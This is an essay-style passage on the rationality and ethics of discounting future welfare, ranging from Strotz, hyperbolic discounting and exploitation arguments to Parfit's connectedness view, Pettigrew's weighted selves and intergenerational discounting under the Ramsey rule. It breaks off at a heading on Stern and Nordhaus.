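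A. C. Pigou blamed discounting on a faulty "telescopic faculty", which makes distant pleasures look small. Alfred Marshall gave the example of a man who goes on a drinking bout when he could have bought a new coat. Irving Fisher mostly agreed, but thought poverty makes present needs so pressing that impatience is partly rational.

By 1937, when Paul Samuelson published his model of choice over time, economists had largely stopped judging preferences. His model used exponential discounting, which discounts the future at a constant rate. His only argument for this was that it was simple to work with. He called several of his assumptions arbitrary and wrote that the idea of basing ethical judgements of policy on such work "deserves the impatience of modern economists".

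### Strotz's result

Robert Strotz gave economists a reason to treat Samuelson's rule as a standard. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he imagined a man who has a fixed stock of goods and chooses the plan for using it up that now seems best to him. Strotz asked whether the man would keep to his plan if he reconsidered it later and everything had turned out as he expected.

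Suppose that in 1956 he decides how much to consume in 1957 and how much in 1958. These years are one and two years away, so he gives them the weights D(1) and D(2). In 1957 he gives them the weights D(0) and D(1). He will confirm his earlier decision only if the ratio between the two weights is the same as before:

D(2)/D(1) = D(1)/D(0)

For this to hold for all dates, each year of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion. Since D(0) is 1, the discount function must be D(t) = d^t, where d is a constant discount factor. If d is 1, he doesn't discount at all. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, points out that an exponential discounter's comparison of two future goods doesn't depend on the present moment. The discounter needs to know only how good each is and how far apart in time they are.

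The most familiar alternative is the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1+kt). Suppose one man discounts this way, with k = 1 per day, and another discounts exponentially, with a factor of 0.5 per day. Each chooses between 10 units of welfare on one day and 15 units on the next.

| Present value of | 10 units now | 15 units tomorrow | 10 units in ten days | 15 units in eleven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
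| Hyperbolic discounter | 10 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Exponential discounter | 10 | 7.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0073 |

The hyperbolic discounter won't wait a day for the larger good when he can have the smaller one now, but he will wait when both are far off. If he goes on discounting in the same way, his preference will reverse as the goods get closer. The two goods are worth the same to him when the smaller is one day away, and after that he prefers the smaller.

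The exponential discounter's preference never reverses. He always takes the smaller good, because 10 units are worth a third more to him than 15 units a day later. He would even take 1 unit today over 1,000 units in ten days, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves slightly less than 1. The hyperbolic discounter would wait for the 1,000 units, which are worth about 91 to him today.

Perfect consistency is therefore compatible with gross imprudence. Callender says that an exponential discounter may be "plotting paths to sure ruin". The spender needs to change very little to become one. If he discounts at 12% a year instead of ignoring the age of seventy altogether, the 25 units he will lose at that age count for about 0.27 today. He will still choose the spree, and he can stand by that choice every year until he suffers the loss.

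A person who discounts the future exponentially may still change his mind about a good once it is past. Callender imagines someone with a steep exponential discount who spends a fortune on a weekend of partying and regrets it on Monday, because he no longer cares about pleasures that are over. If he extended his exponential function into the past, he would value a party more the longer ago it was, which hardly anyone does. His regret does not violate Strotz's condition, which concerns only the plans he can still alter.

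### Discounting from a fixed date

Strotz's result applies only when the weight a person gives a good depends on its distance from the present. He noted that he might look forward to champagne next September 26 because the day was close or because it was his birthday. If only the birthday matters, the weight he gives the champagne won't change as the day approaches.

Discount weights attached to fixed dates give consistent preferences over time, whatever the shape of the discount function. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter measures every delay from 1 January 2030 rather than from the day he is deciding. He will always give 11 January a weight of 1/11 and 12 January 1/12, so on any day, including the 11th itself, he will prefer 15 units on the 12th to 10 units on the 11th.

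Podgorski makes the same point about Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. His attitude to a particular Monday is the same before, during and after it, so his preferences never reverse. Parfit's man who ignores *future* Tuesdays does reverse his preferences, because he minds the pain once Tuesday comes. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. If both men seem irrational because their concern is arbitrary, it is odd that a test of consistency counts only Parfit's man as irrational.

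### The exploitation argument

People often change their minds, so we need to know what is wrong with a reversal. The usual answer is that somebody could exploit it. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter is due to receive 10 units of welfare in ten days.

1. Today a trader offers him 15 units in eleven days instead, for an immediate fee of 0.2 units. The exchange is worth 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 to him, so he accepts.
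2. Ten days later the trader offers him 10 units at once in place of the 15 tomorrow, for a fee of 1 unit. He would be left with 9 units now, which he prefers to 15 tomorrow at a present value of 7.5, so he accepts again.
3. He ends up with 10 units on the tenth day, which he was going to get anyway, and he has paid 1.2 units in fees.
4. If he had refused both offers, he would have had the same 10 units without the fees. He prefers this outcome both today and on the tenth day.
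5. It is irrational to have preferences that lead one to pay for what one could have had for nothing.

Like Dolores with her two pills, he loses by the standards he has at each time, so the argument might work even against a Humean.

Strotz drew a milder conclusion. He saw "nothing patently irrational" about being in an "intertemporal tussle" with oneself, as long as one takes the tussle into account. One can remove a later option, as Ulysses did by having his crew bind him to the mast, or arrange a penalty for choosing it. Or one can choose the best of the plans that one will actually follow. A hyperbolic discounter who foresaw the trader's second offer would refuse the first, because he would realise that he would not wait for the 15 units. He would avoid the fees, but he would still not get the 15 units, which he now prefers.

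### Whether anyone has to keep discounting in the same way

The exploitation argument also assumes that the man will discount in ten days the same way he does today. Callender gives an example in which someone prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. She has both preferences at the same time, so she hasn't reversed a preference. If she is still willing to wait after a year, the trader can't exploit her.

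Callender uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy to explain what is missing:

- *Stationarity*: adding the same delay to two goods doesn't change one's preference between them.
- *Time consistency*: one's preference between two goods with fixed dates doesn't change as the day of decision moves.
- *Invariance*: moving the goods and the day of decision by the same amount makes no difference.

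Any two of these conditions imply the third. Someone who violates Stationarity, as every non-exponential discounter does, must also violate one of the others. But she needn't violate time consistency, because her way of discounting may change with the date. (Podgorski's name for Invariance is "Stationarity", which makes the literature harder to follow.)

Most experimenters question each person only once, so they can't determine which condition people violate. Callender reports that Janssens and colleagues (2017) questioned people in rural Nigeria twice. About 43% were inconsistent over time, but only about half of these also violated Stationarity. People violated Invariance most often. So a single set of answers that fits a hyperbolic curve is poor evidence that someone's preferences will reverse.

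An argument that all non-exponential discounting is irrational must therefore show that reason requires Invariance. Ahmed, who also uses an exploitation argument against discounting for weak psychological connectedness, says that without Invariance a person's patience would depend on the date, and typically grow the longer she had lived. He asks why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. Podgorski replies that one can consider it permissible to become more patient without holding that a long past is a reason to do so.

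People whose other values change can be exploited too. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday may pay to exchange fruit on both days. But we don't usually call people irrational because their tastes change, or because they turn from their career to their family.

According to Callender, the best argument for Invariance is the familiar one that mere position in time is arbitrary. This premise completes the case for exponential discounting, but the case then no longer relies on coherence alone. Podgorski objects that a near-biased person disputes the premise. Anyone who accepts it can also ask the exponential discounter why he gives tomorrow half the weight of today.

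Podgorski suggests a way to avoid requiring Invariance. Perhaps someone who discounts in a certain way is committed to endorsing the same way of discounting for his future self, whether or not he will discount that way. And perhaps it is irrational to endorse, at a single time, a pattern of preferences that would make one exploitable. The irrationality would then lie in attitudes he holds at one time, so even Hedden could accept it. The man who comes to care more about his family would not be irrational on this view, because he needn't have endorsed his later values when he was young.

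It is hard to say what "endorsing" means. It can't mean believing that the preferences are rational, since a person might have good evidence, perhaps from philosophers, that exploitable preferences are rational. It can't mean wanting to have them either. A man who favours today over tomorrow, but cares equally about all later days, should want to be time-neutral next year, because he would then do what he now prefers. Podgorski leaves the problem open.

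### Whether it is irrational to be exploitable

Callender doubts that exploitation matters much in any case. The trader has to know when his victim will change her mind and at what prices, and few of us ever meet such a trader. Callender compares a person who gives three successive periods the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with one who gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second person isn't an exponential discounter, but she may die before the difference matters, or nobody may ever offer her a bet that exploits it.

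A defender of the argument can answer that the trader only reveals a conflict that exists whether or not he turns up. Podgorski reports two other objections that withstand this reply better. Isaac Levi and Hedden point out that the victim never controls both choices at once. If she did, she would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Richard Pettigrew argues that exploitable preferences may still serve a person better, by her own present standards, than any alternative. If she became time-neutral, she would avoid the trader, but she would also turn down 5 units now to get 10 in a month, which she presently thinks is a bad bargain.

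Callender's more serious objection is that people change for good reasons. If someone bought a bright orange car just because he had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find him strange rather than admirably rational. If we required consistency only in a person's ultimate preferences, such as a preference for whichever ice cream he will enjoy most, no experiment could show that anyone was inconsistent, because we could always redescribe an apparent reversal as the same ultimate preference in new circumstances.

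Concern for one's future can even produce inconsistency. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a properly forward-looking person cares about his overall well-being in all future periods, not just his pleasure in each, and must therefore be time-inconsistent. Suppose a man's well-being today consists of today's pleasure, plus 0.4 times his overall well-being tomorrow, plus 0.16 times his overall well-being the day after. His well-being tomorrow already includes 0.4 times the following day's pleasure. So today he gives tomorrow's pleasure a weight of 0.4 and the following day's pleasure a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.32.

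The first day of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by 60%, and the second reduces the remaining weight by only 20%. Today he prefers 15 units the day after tomorrow to 10 units tomorrow, because their weighted values are 4.8 and 4. When tomorrow comes, he will prefer the 10 units, because the weighted values will be 10 and 6. If he cared only about his pleasure today and his overall well-being tomorrow, the weights for tomorrow and the day after would be 0.4 and 0.16, and he would be consistent. It is hard to believe that taking a less direct interest in the day after tomorrow would make him more rational.

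Callender also attacks Invariance. He thinks we can't separate time from what it brings, such as ageing and death. When he was young, he never filled his car's tank because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the petrol. If we try to remove these effects by moving the whole world a year along the timeline, we only rename the dates. He suggests treating time as we treat distance. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell, and economists don't explain this by a pure preference about space.

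This is a good reason to doubt that experimenters have ever measured pure time preference. But the question about the spender still makes sense, because he knows that he will be alive at seventy and how miserable he will be. We can ask whether he may care less about that misery simply because it is forty years away. Callender allows that consistency is a reasonable standard when little will change, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning.

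### Impatience without time preference

A person with no time preference may give the same answers as a hyperbolic discounter. A delayed reward may never arrive, and a time-neutral person should allow for this. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts with a known and constant hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something will go wrong. If the rate is λ, the chance that the reward survives a delay of t is e^(−λt), so a risk-neutral person will discount exponentially.

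Usually nobody knows the hazard rate. A person then has to average the chances of survival over all the rates that he thinks possible. At short delays, the high rates pull the average down quickly. At long delays, almost all the remaining chance comes from the low rates, so another day makes little difference. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains that Sozou used an exponential distribution of possible rates. If the mean rate is k, the calculation is

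∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt)

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards. The result is exactly the hyperbolic function. In Sozou's experimental evidence, too, people's short-term choices fit a hazard rate that falls as the delay grows.

Let k be 1 per day again, and compare the near-biased man with a time-neutral man who is unsure of the hazard. The same hazard threatens both goods, and the time-neutral man will hear if anything goes wrong.

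| Choice | Near-biased and certain | Neutral and unsure of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Today: 10 now or 15 tomorrow | 10 against 7.5 | 10 against 7.5 |
| Today: 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven | 0.91 against 1.25 | 0.91 against 1.25 |
| Ten days later, if nothing has gone wrong: 10 now or 15 tomorrow | 10 against 7.5 | 10 against 13.75 |

An experimenter who questioned them only today couldn't tell them apart. After ten days, the neutral man has learned that the hazard is probably low. He now puts the chance of surviving another day at 11/12, so he waits for the 15 units as he planned. He is more patient than he was ten days ago, which violates Invariance, but he has a good reason for the change and the trader can't exploit him.

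Sozou's explanation covers people whose choices look hyperbolic when asked once, but not people who reverse their preferences as a reward approaches without learning anything new. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the explanation also leaves out simple dislike of waiting, which probably accounts for some of the impatience observed in experiments.

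The difference matters when we judge people for impatience. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow tests, children could have a larger reward if they waited for the experimenter to come back, but nobody told them how long that would take. Callender cites McGuire and Kable (2013), who argue that it is often rational for a child in this position to give up. He thinks steep hyperbolic discounting may likewise be rational for people who can't count on food, shelter or a long life, and that governments might do better to make their lives safer than to treat their impatience. These arguments don't excuse the spender, because the spender knows what is coming.

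### What it would take to rule out discounting

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a recent defence of the exponential rule, divides neutrality into two claims: that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future, and that its calendar date shouldn't matter. The paper derives time consistency from the first claim and Invariance from the second. Time consistency and Invariance together give Stationarity, and so exponential discounting.

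The obvious objection to Invariance is that people rightly care about dates such as birthdays. The paper favours an answer by Steele (2021), who counts champagne on one's birthday as a different good from champagne on another day. We can then assume Invariance and concentrate on people who change their minds merely because the present has moved. Greene (2021) holds, more strictly, that a preference is irrational if it is even partly based on pure time preference. The paper doubts that we can always identify such a part. Someone may say that a baseball game is too far away when the traffic is putting him off. He would go if he could walk there, but it doesn't follow that part of his reluctance is a pure dislike of distance.

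This derivation uses a much weaker form of neutrality than Sidgwick's. The man who halves the weight of welfare every day satisfies it, because both conditions allow the interval between two goods to count. To exclude him, the paper introduces a stricter condition, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must prefer it whenever either car arrives, even if the blue car would come today and the red one in a hundred years. Apart from practical complications such as old age, this condition permits only a discount rate of zero. The paper tentatively suggests that nobody can defend so strong a condition without giving up Hume's view that only sets of preferences, not single ones, are open to criticism. Someone who would rather have the blue car today isn't contradicting himself, so a critic has to show that he is wrong to care when a car arrives.

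## Whether a weaker tie to one's later self justifies caring less about it

Someone may care less about his old age because he expects the man he will be at seventy to remember little of his present life and share few of his plans or opinions, so that the tie between them will be weak. Parfit's imprudent young man thinks like this. If he is right, he can care less about his old age without having a pure time preference, which would mean discounting it just because it is later.

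### Links and chains

The argument relies on a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke explain this by relations among a person's mental states at different times. In an example from Ahmed, someone sees a red car in the morning and remembers it that afternoon. The memory directly links the person in the morning to the person in the afternoon.

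Psychological connectedness consists of psychological links between a person at different times, and it comes in degrees. Parfit called it strong when there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. A man of thirty is strongly connected to himself tomorrow but probably not to himself at seventy.

Psychological continuity requires only an unbroken chain of strong connections. If the man is strongly connected to himself tomorrow, and then to himself the day after, and so on for forty years, he is continuous with the old man even if hardly any direct connections last the whole time. On Parfit's theory, they are the same person because such a chain joins them and doesn't branch.

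Bishop Butler complained in 1736 that a theory like Locke's would undermine our special concern for our own future. Parfit accepted a milder version of this and used it to defend discounting:

1. Two relations give a person reason to be specially concerned about his own future, namely connectedness and continuity.
2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over long periods.
3. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree.
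4. So a person can rationally care less about his further future.

### A discount for connectedness, not for time

Suppose two men will each suffer a painful illness in forty years. One will lead an ordinary life until then. The other is about to fall into a dreamless sleep and will wake just before the illness, with his memories and plans intact. Someone who discounts for time would give the two illnesses the same weight. On Parfit's argument, the sleeper has little reason to discount his illness, because he will still be closely connected to the man who suffers it. But a man who knows that an injury next week will destroy most of his memories and change his character may have grounds for heavily discounting what he will suffer soon afterwards.

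Parfit defended caring less about one's later self when the connection to it is weaker. This differs from what the philosopher C. I. Lewis called "fractional prudence", which discounts the future simply because it is later. But Brink points out that temporal neutrality rules out both discounts, because it requires equal concern for all parts of a life, however closely they are connected.

The argument doesn't support complete indifference. Since continuity is also a ground for concern, and doesn't fade, some concern should remain at any distance. Ahmed suggests one way of combining the two:

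weight of welfare after t years = (1 − λ) × C(t) + λ

Here C(t) is the proportion of the person's present links that will survive for t years, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of continuity. Suppose a tenth of a man's links at thirty will survive until he is seventy. If λ is 0.3, his welfare at seventy gets a weight of 0.37. The spree that gains him 10 units now and loses him 25 at seventy is just worthwhile, because the loss counts for 9.25. If λ is 0.4, the weight rises to 0.46 and the loss counts for 11.5, so he should refuse. The spender gives his old age no weight, which the formula supports only if continuity doesn't matter and none of his links will survive.

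The argument still implies that a person's later selves are more like other people than we usually assume. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, a dissertation by Shane Frederick, describes a more extreme view, on which the stages of one life are as deeply separate as different individuals. Parfit's argument requires only that a distant stage be somewhat like another person. If so, a man who saves for his old age is doing something a little like helping a relative, and the claim that he automatically gets his money back is less reassuring. A self-interest theorist then has less ground for calling a careless young man irrational, though the young man may still be open to the moral criticism that Parfit thought should replace the charge of irrationality in such cases.

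Brink explains connectedness as the influence of some mental states and actions on others, whether within one life or between different lives. Old friends often influence each other's opinions and plans. If such influence justifies special concern for oneself, it may also justify some for one's friends.

### Brink's reply

Brink thinks Parfit's premises support a stronger conclusion than the one he draws. If concern should be proportional to the relations that justify it, a weaker tie to one's later self makes caring less about it appropriate, not just permissible. A woman who cared equally about every part of her life would then care too much about her old age. Parfit could answer that a close tie permits extra concern without requiring it, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ties give her her reason to care.

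Brink also objects that this reasoning can weaken our prudential reasons to improve ourselves, even though self-improvement is one of the most obvious things prudence requires. An addict who gives up his addiction may have to give up the outlook and way of life that went with it. A neo-Nazi who learns tolerance changes even more. If these changes weaken connectedness, then on Parfit's argument both have less prudential reason to make them, since the benefits will go to somebody rather like a stranger.

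He thinks one mistake the argument makes is to treat change as a loss of connection. Someone who changes her career after reconsidering her abilities and responsibilities is still connected to her earlier self, because her earlier thinking led to the change. Changes of character also preserve the connection, so long as the person plays a suitable part in bringing them about.

This is a good point, but it weakens the objection about self-improvement. If the addict reforms by his own efforts, he remains well connected to the man he becomes, so Parfit needn't say that the addict has less reason to reform. The objection then applies mainly to improvements from outside, such as a drug that removes the craving and much of the personality with it. Brink's point also doesn't cover ordinary forgetting, which breaks links without the person doing anything.

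Brink next objects that a theory of identity has to use continuity, not connectedness. Thomas Reid raised the underlying problem against Locke in 1785. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, because a man may be well connected at seventy to himself at fifty, and at fifty to himself at thirty, without being well connected at seventy to himself at thirty. Continuity does carry over, and it doesn't weaken over time.

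Parfit can accept all of this as an account of identity, but he doesn't think concern has to follow identity. He thinks connectedness matters in its own right. Reid's problem doesn't show otherwise, because concern doesn't have to be transitive. I may care a lot about my friend, who cares a lot about her cousin, without caring much about the cousin.

Brink's last reply is that the argument confuses a whole with its parts. A woman's thirties may be more closely connected to her forties than to her eighties, but her forties and eighties are equally parts of her life. If the agent is the whole person, she has no reason to favour her forties over her eighties. Parfit had considered this reply and objected that all the members of an extended family are equally relatives, yet a man's cousin has a weaker claim to his estate than his children do. Brink answers that an estate belongs to one member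 of the family, so the example takes the viewpoint of a single part. If something belonged to the whole family, he argues, an equal division would seem right.

He is probably right about the family property, but whether a person's future is like it depends on his earlier claim that the whole person decides and the present self only acts as its representative. A reader who wasn't convinced by that claim in the argument about compensation has no new reason to accept it here.

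### Ahmed's objection from uneven fading

Ahmed calls Parfit's idea ingenious because connectedness comes in degrees and seems to fade just as a defender of discounting would want, but he objects that it fades unevenly. He compares a person's present mental states to a lump made of equal numbers of polonium-212 atoms, which decay very quickly, and uranium-235 atoms, which decay very slowly. Memories of everyday events are like the polonium, and character traits are like the uranium. The lump loses its original atoms fast at first, but once most of the polonium has gone, the proportion lost each day is tiny.

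In his deliberately exaggerated example, Alice loses half of her memory links and a fifth of her character links each day. Both kinds count equally towards her connectedness.

| Days from now | Memory links left | Character links left | Connectedness | As a share of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 44.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 31.9% | 72% |
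| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 80% |

If Alice weights her future welfare by connectedness, delaying a benefit from today to tomorrow reduces its value to her by 35%, while delaying it from two days away to three reduces it by only 28%. So she doesn't discount exponentially, and if she discounts in the same way every day, her own choices can leave her worse off. Suppose she is due 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she will give up 21 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she will give up those 30 for 20.8 on Wednesday. She ends up with 0.2 fewer units on Wednesday and no more on any other day.

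Giving some weight to continuity doesn't make Alice's discounting exponential. It is like adding a third substance to the lump that never decays, and the proportion lost still gets smaller over time. Alice could weight future welfare by the probability that she will still be continuous with whoever enjoys it. Ahmed agrees that this would plausibly make her an exponential discounter. But she would then only be allowing for the possibility that she won't survive, which a neutral person also does, and Parfit wanted to justify a discount even when survival is certain.

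An obvious objection is that nobody knows how fast their mental links will fade. Ahmed replies that Parfit's claim is about how people ought to weigh their future, so it should also hold for someone who did know. Besides, Alice only needs to know that some links last longer than others.

Parfit might do better to leave out the trivial memories, since he allowed that some links could count for more than others. Forgetting a red car doesn't seem to be a reason for Alice to care less about next week. But the problem remains unless all the important links fade at the same rate, and a person's love of her children will probably outlast her enthusiasm for tennis.

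Ahmed also has to assume Invariance, that Alice discounts in the same way whatever the date. He thinks Parfit can't give this up, because on Parfit's view only her ties to her future self matter. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies that these ties may themselves vary from day today. Alice is much more closely connected to her next day's self on the day her first child is born than on an ordinary day in March, when she does nothing that she will remember the next day. She may then discount less steeply on the day of the birth, for the kind of reason Parfit had in mind.

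Pettigrew concedes that some people's days are all much alike. These people will satisfy Invariance, so Ahmed can still show that some of Parfit's discounters are exploitable. But Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes them irrational, since steadier preferences might serve them worse by their own present standards.

Pettigrew contrasts changing preferences with incoherent beliefs. A man whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. Pettigrew thinks we can show that other degrees of belief would serve this man better on average, because what counts as a good result stays the same. When someone's preferences change, there is no fixed standard for judging how well he has done.

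Alice is harder to excuse than someone whose tastes change, because all her selves share a standard by which she has lost 0.2 units for nothing. Pettigrew can admit that she made a bad pair of choices and still deny that an offer she may never receive is a reason to condemn her whole way of caring about the future. Ahmed's objection wouldn't vindicate prudence anyway, because a being whose links to his later selves all faded at the same fast rate would escape it, however little he cared about his old age.

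### Pettigrew on weighting selves

Pettigrew's subject is broader than discounting. He wants to know how people should choose when their values will change. His character Aneri can train as a police officer or work in conservation for her local council. She now values following rules only slightly more than directing herself, and the police job would frustrate her. But police training tends to change people's values. If she took the job, she would probably come to like its discipline, and it would suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

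His answer is to take a weighted average over her past, present and future selves. When there is no uncertainty about the outcome, this comes to

value of an option = a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + …

where U₁ is how good the outcome is by the values of one self, a₁ is the weight of that self, and so on. Ahmed asked how much a later benefit should count. Pettigrew also asks whose opinion should decide what a benefit is.

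Pettigrew gives two reasons against requiring a person to give every self the same weight. A man might have to act on the values of an older self he barely recognises, and he would feel alienated from his own decisions. Equal weights would also make it too easy to do well by changing one's values to fit one's circumstances. Suppose a man in an oppressive society can either resist and make it slightly better, or teach himself to value life as it is. The numbers below show how good each self thinks the outcome is.

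| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to value the oppression | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Resist | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If he gives all his selves equal weight, he should learn to love the regime, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable. We could avoid it by giving no weight to a future self with such terrible values, but that would not settle milder cases, in which we would say only that somebody had sold out. Pettigrew therefore suggests that a person may give more weight to the selves with whom he is more closely connected, whether by shared memories and beliefs or by shared values.

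Past selves can also matter, because they may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Pettigrew asks us to imagine Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for Roshni's education and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope influence her decision about whether to go. In the same way, a woman who no longer wants to be a musician may give her old ambition some weight if her younger self made sacrifices from which she still benefits.

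Shared values also matter in Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals, who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the young man, and Pettigrew takes this to show that a change of values can weaken the tie between selves. Brink rejects this use of the story. He thinks both men are parts of one life, because the chain between them is unbroken, so prudence requires equal concern for them. If the change had produced a different person, prudence wouldn't require the young man to care about him at all.

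Pettigrew says that few choices of weights are irrational and that the limits he does find are closer to moral ones, so he gives us little ground for calling the spender irrational. His proposal also faces Brink's difficulty about self-improvement. A neo-Nazi who favours selves with similar values will give very little weight to the tolerant man he could become. We can say that his present values are too vile to count, but then we are judging his selves by the worth of their values rather than by how close they are to him.

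### Whether people care less when the tie is weaker

Parfit claimed that people can justifiably care less about a distant self, not that they actually do. Frederick designed a study to help estimate how much discounting Parfit's argument might justify. He asked people to rate how similar they were to themselves at various times in the past and future. He also gave them imaginary choices, such as seven dollars now or ten dollars in 60 days. The similarity ratings did not correlate significantly with people's discount rates. This counts against the idea that a weaker tie to one's later self explains much of ordinary impatience. But choices over short delays are a weak test, because few people expect to become very different in 60 days.

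Psychologists have since asked about more than similarity. Some have adapted a scale of closeness between people, and also asked participants how much they like and care about their future selves. In experiments on the timing of larger changes, people have preferred to receive benefits before they expect to change a lot and to bear burdens afterwards, as we would expect if they cared less about the person they would be after the change.

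In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky both measured and altered people's sense of continuity with their future selves. When people felt less continuity, they were more willing to accept a smaller reward sooner, waited less to save money on a purchase, and wanted a larger premium for receiving a gift card late. The experimental changes matter because a correlation alone could have another cause, such as a carefree temperament that makes people both spend freely and seldom think about who they will be.

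Even so, a person who expects to change may be discounting for ordinary reasons. She may doubt that she will still want what the gift card can buy, and temporal neutrality allows her to take that into account.

Brink can accept these results because he never denied that people discount the future, only that they are right to. If an experimenter makes someone feel distant from her future self and she then becomes less patient, her choice doesn't show whether she is responding sensibly to a weaker tie or making a mistake the experimenter led her into. The ratings also measure how connected people feel to their future selves, while Parfit's argument concerns how connected they actually are.

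Brain research has raised the possibility that patience and generosity have a common source. Soutschek, Ruff and colleagues (2016) reported two studies in *Brain stimulation reveals crucial role of overcoming self-centeredness in self-control*. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporo-parietal junction, a brain region that helps people take a perspective other than their own. Participants chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and between a payment for themselves alone and one that gave them less but also benefited somebody else (Medical Xpress, 2016). Disrupting this region made them discount both delayed rewards and rewards shared with others more steeply.

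It also made them worse at a task that required setting aside their own visual perspective. *Thinking about others and the future* reports that people with a stronger bias towards their own perspective also had a stronger preference for immediate rewards. In an account from the University of Zurich, Soutschek suggests that the region may represent a person's future self "like another person".

Later experiments make that interpretation less certain. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020), in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, scanned people's brains before and after stimulating either the right side of this region or a control site. Stimulating the region made people discount more steeply at longer delays. It also reduced their processing of future events relative to past ones in a task where they imagined themselves at other times. They may have become impatient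 because they thought less about the future, rather than because they felt less sympathy for their future selves. Three members of the original team worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

In *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making* (2020), a separate team, Li, Ball and colleagues, applied a weak current meant to increase activity in the region while people divided money between themselves and a charity. People gave more, which fits the 2016 result. But their choices also became more consistent and more sensitive to the cost of giving, so the current may have improved how they handled information in general. Soutschek and Mattes write in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* that researchers disagree about which kinds of social behaviour the region controls.

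If people do need the same ability to care about their old age and about their neighbours, a self-interest theorist could accept this without changing his mind about reasons. He has to imagine himself at seventy in order to save sensibly, and he may be able to imagine his neighbour just as vividly, but he will still ask why her pain should count for him as his own does.

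## Whether it is wrong to discount other people's future welfare

A person who overspends now will bear the consequences himself later. But suppose a town saves money by burying its waste in cheap drums that will leak in a hundred years. The people who enjoy the savings will be dead by then, and the people who drink the water will get nothing in return, whereas someone who makes a sacrifice within his own life can benefit from it later. If the town council knows the drums will leak and gives this little weight because it is far off, most of us would call that wrong, whether or not we also called it irrational.

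Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, separates these two charges. He thinks a person with a pure time preference is irrational, because such a person does not view all moments as equally parts of one life. He thinks a society that discounts the future in this way is unjust, because "the living take advantage of their position in time to favor their own interests." The charge of irrationality doesn't apply to the council, since the people who will drink the water aren't later stages of anyone on it. A Humean who thinks the spender reasons perfectly well can still think the council treats later people unjustly. Being permitted to discount one's own old age doesn't imply being permitted to discount someone else's life.

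### Ramsey's and Rawls's objections

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation wouldn't discount later enjoyments. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He didn't argue for this judgement, and a weak imagination could explain why people discount without showing that they are mistaken.

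Rawls argues against discounting by appealing to his social contract. He can't simply extend Sidgwick's neutrality from one life to many, because he rejects the utilitarian comparison between a society and a single person. The parties behind the veil of ignorance don't know which generation they belong to. If they discount later periods because these seem less important now, they must admit that the present will seem less important later. They have no ground for favouring either point of view, so they can agree only on a principle that doesn't depend on dates.

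The council can't dismiss this contract as easily as the spender could dismiss the contract between different times of his life, because the council is dealing with other people. An egoist will dismiss both, but he rejects all justice, not only justice to later generations.

### What the discount rate measures

Governments mostly discount money and what it buys, not welfare. Economists usually set the rate with a formula that they call the Ramsey rule:

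r = d + e × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate for extra consumption, d is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. e is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound to someone falls when their consumption rises by 1%.

The formula follows from a condition in Ramsey's paper. Suppose a nation can spend a pound now or invest it at interest rate r. On the best plan, it can't gain by moving a pound from one year to the next, so the value of an extra pound must fall each year by as much as interest adds. This value falls by d because the pound comes later, and by e × g because the people who spend it are richer.

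If d is zero, e is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are, and an extra pound will do them about 14% as much good as it would do us. A temporally neutral planner can accept this discount, since he would also rather give a pound to a poor person than to a rich one if both were alive today. If later people are going to be poorer than we are, g is negative and the same term gives their pounds more weight than ours.

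### Stern and Nordhaus

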